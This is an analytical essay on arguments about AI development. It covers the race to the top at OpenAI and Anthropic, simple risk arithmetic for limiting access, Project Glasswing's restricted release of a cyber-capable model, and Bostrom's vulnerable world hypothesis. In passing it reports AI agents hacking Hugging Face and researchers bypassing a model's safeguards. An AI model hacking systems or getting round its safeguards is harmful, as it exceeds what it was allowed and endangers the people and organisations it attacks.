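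The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. It also did not settle how far a non-profit may restructure itself after making commitments to donors and the public. A lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* called this the central question of the case. Musk said he would appeal.

OpenAI's non-profit form was meant to keep the pursuit of money from making it less careful. By the time of the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. The non-profit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days and two of the directors lost their seats. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the motive behind it all was power and not love of humanity. A more charitable explanation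 is that a careful builder has no influence without computers, and that by 2017 everyone involved thought the computers would cost billions. That explains why the founders changed course, but it weakens the fourth premise, because staying at the frontier then requires the money that threatens a builder's care.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's founding argument differs from Altman's of 2015 in that it concerns the risk from everybody's AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that the company set out to lower this risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He calls the method a "Race to the Top", which should work in three ways: Anthropic publishes its safety techniques and other companies adopt them; its responsible practices attract the best researchers, so competitors copy the practices to keep up; and its detailed accounts of the risks help the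 public oversee the industry.

For him, this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them elsewhere. He says explicitly that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice once a few candidates have done so.

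In this version of the argument, a new developer can do good without winning the race, which improves on the argument that someone other than Google should be first. But Amodei acknowledges that, although a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

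Some people say that anyone this worried about AI should not build it at all. Amodei replied in September 2026 that abstaining deprives humanity of the benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This is a serious objection to every company in the democracies stopping at once while others carry on, but it is a weaker defence of any one company's decision to build AI. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI, Google and Meta would still have been building AI in the United States, and the authoritarian powers would have faced three large American competitors instead of four.

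### What happens when the newcomer speeds up its rivals

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the fifth premise. Suppose that one company will win the race to build powerful AI, and that without the newcomer the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The newcomer has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and if it wins the risk is 4 per cent. If its entry has no effect on its rivals, the total risk falls to 8.2 per cent (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10).

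Now suppose that the rivals hurry because they have a new competitor, and that the risk when one of them wins rises to 12 per cent. The total is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 12, or 9.6 per cent, so the newcomer still makes the world slightly safer. If the rivals' risk rises to 13 per cent, the total is 10.3 per cent, and the world would have been safer without the newcomer, even though it is just as careful as before. The newcomer's effect on total risk breaks even when the rivals' risk rises by about 2.6 percentage points.

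In general, let *w* be the newcomer's chance of winning, *a* its own risk, *b* the rivals' risk without it, and *d* the amount its entry adds to their risk. Entry helps only if

*w*(*b* − *a*) > (1 − *w*)*d*.

The left side is what the world gains when the careful company wins, and the right side is what it loses when a hurried rival wins.

| Newcomer's chance of winning | Newcomer's risk | Rivals' risk after it enters | Total risk (10% without it) |
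|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4% | 10% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 4% | 12% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 4% | 13% | 10.3% |
| 30% | 6% | 12% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 4% | 9% | 7.5% |

In the fourth row, competition has made the newcomer itself less careful, which is enough to cancel the benefit. In the fifth, the newcomer is simply less likely to win. A company that notices this has a reason to try harder, which may raise its rivals' risk again. The last row is Amodei's race to the top, in which the newcomer's example makes its rivals safer.

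The assumption of a single winner also makes the case for the newcomer look stronger. Suppose instead that any company at the frontier can cause a catastrophe, whoever is ahead. If the existing companies together carry a 10 per cent risk and the newcomer adds an independent 4 per cent, the total is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96, or 13.6 per cent. The newcomer would raise the total risk even if it were safer than each of the others. To keep the total at 10 per cent, it would have to reduce the others' combined risk to about 6 per cent.

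This second picture fits the accidents of 2026 better. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hack did not depend on any developer winning the race to build AI.

Nobody can measure how much OpenAI intensified the AI race, because we cannot observe what would have happened since 2015 without it. There is good evidence that it had some effect. Before the launch, Musk insisted on announcing a billion dollars of funding so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits huge counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried out a competing chatbot within a few months. Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer of 2022 and had held it back, partly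 for fear of setting off a race, but the race started anyway.

### Whether the care survives

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. In the thread announcing this, he wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but believe they must build AI themselves despite the risk because "no one else will act responsibly". That belief, as Coxon describes it, is the argument's third premise. He called the result a "hubristic gamble" that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack".

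Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered the next day that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Resignations alone are weak evidence about a company, since the people who leave are the ones most unhappy with it. Hubinger's agreement is stronger evidence because he stayed and has more reason than most to think well of Anthropic's safety work.

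About two weeks before Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, which evaluates AI models independently. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an accident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. If he is right, even the most careful company may not be careful enough, and comparing it with its rivals will not reveal that.

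Anthropic's promises have also changed. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) notes that the company removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Amodei wrote two months later that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This commitment is much weaker because it depends on the company's leaders reaching a conclusion they have a strong incentive to avoid.

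David Robinson made a different complaint about OpenAI when he resigned in October 2026 and explained his decision in *The Atlantic*. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he wrote that OpenAI had thrived "by trial and error" and was sprinting from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He said that AI companies don't know how to work this way, but that other people do.

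Robinson challenges the third premise, which infers that worried developers will be careful. He describes people who worry sincerely but lack the habits that make a dangerous workplace safe, which is a more fundamental criticism than the charge that money corrupts. Most people who know how to run a nuclear plant or an airline safely work outside the AI industry, and few of them became known for warning about AI.

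In its defence, OpenAI told reporters that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the week Robinson resigned, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Shelving a launch in the middle of a race is expensive, so it is better evidence of care than any statement, but it also shows that OpenAI still made the decision itself.

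### Whether good practice spreads

The race to the top depends on rivals copying the careful company. The best example so far is probably the policies in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR had been promoting the idea to all of them. The others may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have been responding to the same pressure.

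The events of 2026 are just as hard to interpret. After Amodei called for companies to slow down and give outside evaluators access, Altman backed the plan, and the White House accord that AI companies signed in September recommended similar access. Anthropic's example may well have helped. But Coxon credits "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" with making agreements between American companies more viable, and a frightening accident could have changed the industry's position even if Anthropic had not existed.

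Bad practice can spread too. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The policy sets conditions for doing so, including a public announcement, but it still lets a less careful company influence a more careful one's standards.

That leaves Amodei's account of recruitment as the main direct evidence for his mechanism. He is in a good position to know what candidates tell him, but he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and nobody outside the company seems to have tested his account. The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits can see and that cost little, such as publishing research. Most of the worried people now want delay, and the mechanism gives much less reason to expect that from a rival. A rival that delayed a model for three months would lose customers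 at once and might gain only a few recruits.

### Whether somebody else would build it anyway

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped make modern AI possible, rejects the first step of the argument. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work, he described how he had once talked himself out of taking the dangers seriously so that he could keep doing work he loved. He wrote that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because only it will use AI morally, and that the companies and the government say the same about beating China. He thinks no company and neither country is prepared to build the technology safely.

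Whether AI will be built anyway depends partly on how many people believe it will be. An engineer who expects the race to continue without her has little reason to leave, and if every engineer reasons like that, the race continues. Coxon told *Time* that his colleagues felt something close to resignation and were trying to make their own part of the race as safe as possible. Stanciuc calls this a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real but believes they can't stop alone.

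That does not make the premise false, because one person who recognizes the trap is still caught in it. Bengio himself recalls the American offer of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. History supports Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible. But only the weak version of the premise, that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI, is clearly plausible. The strong version, that they will build it just as soon even if the most capable safety-minded researchers refuse to help, is much less certain. A delay of a few years could matter a lot if safety researchers can use the time, and Amodei himself now argues that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

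If only the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice and leave, the companies keep the people who worry least and lose the staff most likely to object to a reckless launch. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Leaving does the most good if those who go take up work that constrains the companies from outside, as Benton did at METR, or if enough people leave to slow the companies down, though a researcher deciding whether to resign cannot know how many others will follow.

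Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal last year to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it and that it has a plan to secure billions more. He writes that LawZero answers to no shareholders and is "running our own race" to avoid losing control of AI. He has stronger safety credentials than almost anyone, and public money may distort an organisation's judgement less than the prospect of a share sale. But OpenAI had no shareholders in 2015 either, and its founders gave up on a pure non-profit when they decided they needed billions of dollars. LawZero's independence will come under similar pressure if its AI has to keep pace with the frontier companies' models to be useful.

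## The argument that fewer people should have access

A company that has built a dangerous model, however carefully, has to decide who may use it. Many people who worry about AI would limit access to a few users, because each additional one might misuse the model or make a terrible mistake.

If each of *n* independent holders has a probability *p* of causing harm in a given year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This yearly risk depends on both the number of holders and the risk from each, and the cumulative risk grows over time.

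| Holders | Yearly risk from each | Total risk in one year | Total risk in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 26% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

When the risks are small, the total is close to *n* times *p*, so thirty holders who are each ten times safer than an ordinary one are together about as dangerous as three ordinary ones. A developer can cut the risk by admitting fewer people or by making each of them less able to do harm, for example with software that blocks dangerous requests.

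Even with only three holders, a 1 per cent annual risk from each gives a 26 per cent risk over a decade, so restricting access alone mostly delays the harm. The problem is worst for tools that almost anyone could use. Nick Bostrom starts from such tools in his vulnerable world hypothesis, which is that some level of technology makes devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

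### What the formula leaves out

The risks from different holders are rarely independent. Suppose that thirty companies use the same model, and that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw in it makes every copy misbehave. The yearly risk of a failure is then 1 per cent, rather than the 26 per cent it would be if each company had a separate 1 per cent risk, but the flaw would affect all thirty companies at once.

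Holders also have different motives. Suppose that 29 hospitals each have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a criminal gang has a one-in-five chance. The total risk is about 20 per cent. Excluding the gang reduces it to 0.3 per cent, while excluding all the hospitals instead leaves it at about 20 per cent. Choosing holders well can therefore reduce the risk much more than limiting their number, as long as whoever chooses can tell safe holders from dangerous ones and doesn't abuse the position.

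Some holders would use the model to protect everyone else. If 27 security firms joined three existing holders, and each of the thirty carried a 1 per cent risk, the total risk would rise from 3 to 26 per cent. To bring it back to 3 per cent, the firms would have to repair enough weak points to cut each holder's risk to 0.1 per cent. If each firm instead carried one hundredth of the risk of each original holder, admitting all 27 would add only about a quarter of a percentage point, and even modest repairs would make up for that.

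### When any one of many can act

Careful, well-meaning people with access can still do something harmful. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each of them judges the value of the step with some error, so a bad step will be taken if even one person overestimates its value badly enough.

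Suppose that ten people can each release an unsafe AI model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. In the paper's model, the errors follow a bell curve. When the true value of an action is one standard deviation below zero, a single person wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four people does so about half the time.

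One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have done it, and in 1859 one of them, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a step. If ten inspectors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a safe release, together they will block about 40 per cent of safe releases. Having many inspectors protects well against dangerous models, but it can keep many useful ones off the market.

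Giving the decision to one person would remove the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a rule that only the tallest member of the group may act. In the example of the ten people, this would cut the risk of a wrong release from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. A majority vote would be far safer than letting one member decide, because at least six of the ten would have to make the same mistake. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is about three in a million. The advantage shrinks if they all rely on the same faulty safety test.

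Other remedies don't need a common decision-maker. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this fails if the information is dangerous or if they still disagree afterwards. Each person can also discount their optimism by asking how valuable the step would be if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In the paper's model, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead if their estimate of the step's value is positive, but when four people can act, each should go ahead only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

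Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs. They point out that national laws only move the problem from individuals to countries, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. A vote among only those able to act has a similar weakness, because it leaves out people who thought the project was dangerous and so never developed the ability to carry it out. For example, a vote among frontier AI companies would leave out everyone who refused to build frontier AI, so it would probably lean towards release.

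Whistleblowers are the hardest case for all these remedies. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The paper replies that a wider electorate might have supported him, and that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well than those that didn't.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that people often bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting, which is a reason for suspicion when a company with a lead in AI uses the argument against its rivals. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* adds that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone, since people who allow for it can largely avoid it. The curse is a good argument for consulting others before releasing a dangerous model. It supports letting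 fewer people make that decision only where the people who could release the model will not consult, vote or discount their own judgement.

### The case against restriction

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that restricting models could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and perhaps licences to develop them. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

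He argues that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, can be used for almost anything, so nobody can guarantee that it will do no harm. A developer who has to give such a guarantee can only keep the model private and sell the public a narrow service based on it. The people with the full model then have a great advantage over everyone else. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, anyone who wants money or power will try to train such a model, steal one, or get a job at an organisation that has one. Only the rich, the ruthless and a few insiders would then hold the most powerful technology in the world, and nobody else would have the means to resist them.

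Howard thinks that if AI turns out to be less powerful, licensing would merely be unnecessary and cause some regulatory capture that society could live with. He therefore thinks restriction would do the most damage if AI is very powerful, which is the case it is meant for. He would rather regulate what people do with models. People who cause harm would be liable, companies would have to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would better protect places an attacker might use, such as chemical laboratories.

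Howard also says that most people will use powerful models to create and protect. That is surely true, but the total risk depends more on the worst users than on typical ones. If a million people have a model and one in a million is malicious, there will be an attacker, and Howard's argument works only if the other 999,999 can stop him. They might stop a fraud or a computer virus, but they would have much less chance against an engineered disease that spreads for weeks before anyone notices it.

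Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a different case against restriction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to change society as earlier general-purpose technologies did and to remain under human control. They reject non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous technology out of most people's hands, and would rely mainly on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

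Narayanan and Kapoor consider non-proliferation infeasible and probably counterproductive. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay, lists four kinds of resilience: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and policy skills that any defence requires, taking measures that would help however AI develops, and taking measures that make sense only if people stay in control of it.

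The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues, in the education researcher Stephen Downes's summary, that extraordinary interventions punish harms that have not happened yet, limit the freedom of people who did not cause them, and bypass the normal processes of government. It also acknowledges that the main difficulty with its own approach, resilience, is that many more people need to act. A handful of companies can restrict a model in an afternoon, but thousands of hospitals, banks and water suppliers would each have to improve their own defences.

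Resilience has an advantage over secrecy because a repaired program stays repaired whoever gets the model next, while a restriction can fail permanently once someone publishes a single copy of the model. But repairs may come too late, and how late depends on the kind of attack. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days. Scientists developed Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 faster than any earlier vaccine, and it still took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome for regulators to approve the first ones. The case for restricting access is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking.

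### Project Glasswing

The clearest test of this argument so far has been in hacking. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but did not plan to release it to the public because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partner organisations that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

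Anthropic picked the recipients itself, though it was also talking to US officials about the model. Its reasons were that the partners' software makes up a very large share of what attackers could target, and that defenders needed a head start because other developers would soon have similar models. In June it added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and for most could affect more than 100 million people.

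This policy was more careful than just cutting the number of holders. Anthropic chose organisations with strong reasons to defend their systems and little reason to attack anyone else's, and it required the newcomers to meet its security standards. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls the scheme differential access, meaning defenders get a dangerous ability before others do.

Outside reviewers confirmed part of Anthropic's account of the danger. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Tom Quinn reported for the technology news site Digit that the institute could not tell whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

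In June, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Glasswing had paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that if such a model were widely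 available, organisations would probably have to repair software much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

These findings support a temporary restriction. Attackers need a working exploit, and Mythos Preview had its clearest lead in producing them. Defenders could already do much of their searching with commercially available models, so withholding Mythos Preview from most of them set them back less than it did attackers. Defenders still lost some benefit, because a model that can prove a flaw is exploitable saves people from checking false alarms.

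### Who drew up the list

Some critics agreed that Mythos Preview was dangerous but objected to a private company deciding who could have it. *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* accepts that Anthropic's staff are well-meaning and that somebody had to control access. It argues that they still lacked the legitimacy to make decisions with such large geopolitical effects, and that they made them without agreed criteria and without answering to anyone. It considers the simple rule that credible defenders should get a model first. An American company will tend to count the firms that protect American consumers as credible defenders, while citizens of a smaller country might name their own government's cybersecurity agency.

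Anthropic's later explanation of its criteria only partly answers this. A threshold of 100 million people makes sense for reducing the total damage, but every hospital, bank and power station in a country of five million would fall below it. Such a country could benefit if its suppliers were on the list, though it would have no say in whether they were. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* (Prakash, 2026) includes even a country as large as India among those asking for fair access. Prakash thought India would be safer with more open-source tools than with a foreign company's model.

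Madhavi Singh argued in the competition-policy magazine ProMarket that Glasswing might break American antitrust law. Google could use Mythos Preview to secure its browser, but smaller rivals could not, and the security company CrowdStrike was a partner while many smaller security firms were left out. She also found it unclear how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She suggested that the companies could ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement in advance, as medical suppliers did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the department could limit what they shared and how long their exclusive access lasted.

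Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body bringing together companies and public agencies might eventually run such work. Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* compares this possibility with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear utility joined after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Such a body could at least publish its criteria and hear complaints from organisations it rejected. Setting one up before April would have taken time that Anthropic thought defenders did not have. That is a fair excuse for the first list but a weaker one for the second, which came two months later.

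### From fifty organisations to everyone

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release of a model like Mythos Preview, but a week later it put such a model on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the release followed that statement. The public version came nine weeks after the first announcement.

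The public version, Fable 5, had much the same general abilities, but the company blocked the ones that had caused the alarm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that questions about cybersecurity or biology went to an older model, Opus 4.8. A small group of trusted organisations received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards.

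The quick release could mean that the original warning was exaggerated, or that Anthropic had used the time to build safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. In terms of the formula, Anthropic had stopped relying on a small *n* and was trying to make *p* small enough for hundreds of millions of users.

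That attempt ran into trouble within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It later tested the bypass and found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

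Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had given no specific details of its security concern. It said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Organisations that wanted Mythos Preview in April could have made the same complaint about Anthropic's own list. However, a company withholding a product it has never sold does less damage than a government withdrawing one that people already use.

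The outcome looks a lot like the arrangement Howard warned about. The public uses a filtered service, selected organisations have a more capable version, and Anthropic's staff control the full model. He seems to have been wrong, at least so far, about how rigid it would be. Access grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

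### How long a restriction can last

A company can restrict only its own models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to nine months. If the count starts in April 2026, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. The estimate is for AI in general, so the gap in hacking could be shorter or longer. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards.

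Once somebody publishes a model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The months before publication are valuable only if defenders use them well.

The early results were mixed. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed only 75. This was partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Even after a flaw is fixed, users are not protected until they install the fix.

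Defence did lag behind attack, as supporters of restriction had warned, but mostly because there were too few people to check and fix flaws. Restricting a model doesn't fix that shortage. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos Preview, but argues that money and attention should now go to stronger defences. It notes that the Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. If governments don't strengthen defences, each new model will be another reason to restrict access, and each restriction will stop working as soon as open models catch up.

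For hacking, a head start of six to nine months could help a lot if there are enough people to fix the flaws. For biological weapons it may be much too short, since a country might need years to improve its disease surveillance, ventilation and vaccine production. A restriction that lasted for years would have to cover every developer able to train or publish an equivalent model, including those in other countries, and no single company could impose that.

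## The argument for a central authority in an emergency

No single company can restrict everyone else's models, so some people conclude that preventing the worst harms requires a central authority with power over everyone who could cause them. They add that the authority must exist before an emergency, because nobody could set one up in time during one. This argument combines two bridging premises, safety in small numbers and lack of time. Its best-known source is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper is mostly about weapons and engineered diseases, with AI as one example among several.

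### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once a ball is drawn, people can't put it back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball more through luck than care.

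Bostrom's main thought experiment is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

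Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down completely.

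The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
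- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that need cooperation between states, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of population, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify harm bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

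He describes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation, and they call for different remedies.

| How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Near-perfect policing in every state |
| A few powerful states have strong reasons to attack | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first would win | Global governance |
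| Very many people each do a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before using it |

Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the second row, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone less careful. Watching ordinary citizens would do little about such a race. He thinks stronger domestic policing could make conflict between states worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax and conscript their people effectively. AI belongs in the first row only if it lets individuals make something like an engineered plague.

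### From the hypothesis to surveillance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police people far more effectively, or establish global governance. He thinks stopping technological development altogether would itself be a catastrophe, though he supports slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Suppose devastating civilisation could take anywhere from one to 100,000 people willing to do it, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people covers only 0.3 of one of those five ranges, which lowers the chance of devastation by about 6 percentage points. Bostrom similarly estimates that it would cut this kind of risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent.

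That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy civilisation alone, a police force that stopped 99.99 per cent of them would probably still miss at least one. As an example of better policing, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious activity, and officers can send police or a drone. If it cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of global output. The same technology could also help a small group seize power.

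States would have to cooperate too. Bostrom argues that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, other states could not accept even one country that respected its citizens' privacy and so refused to monitor them.

Bostrom argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because a surveillance system takes years to build, and within days of a laboratory publishing a discovery, a blogger might explain how to misuse it. Treaties are also slow. Decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. One option is to build the system and leave most of it switched off, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing this risk by requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system.

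Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. He says it gives only a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning a real reason that others can outweigh, but many critics treat all this as a policy programme. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such measures because he thinks people already know them. He also recommends smaller steps first, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines.

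An example with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the caveats. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true and civilisation will face devastation this century. Suppose also that a central authority would prevent half of that devastation, and that a lasting world tyranny would be as bad as the devastation itself. The authority is then worth having only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If the tyranny would be twice as bad, the limit falls to 2.5 points. The second figure is more realistic, because civilisation might recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, while a world government with perfect surveillance might never fall.

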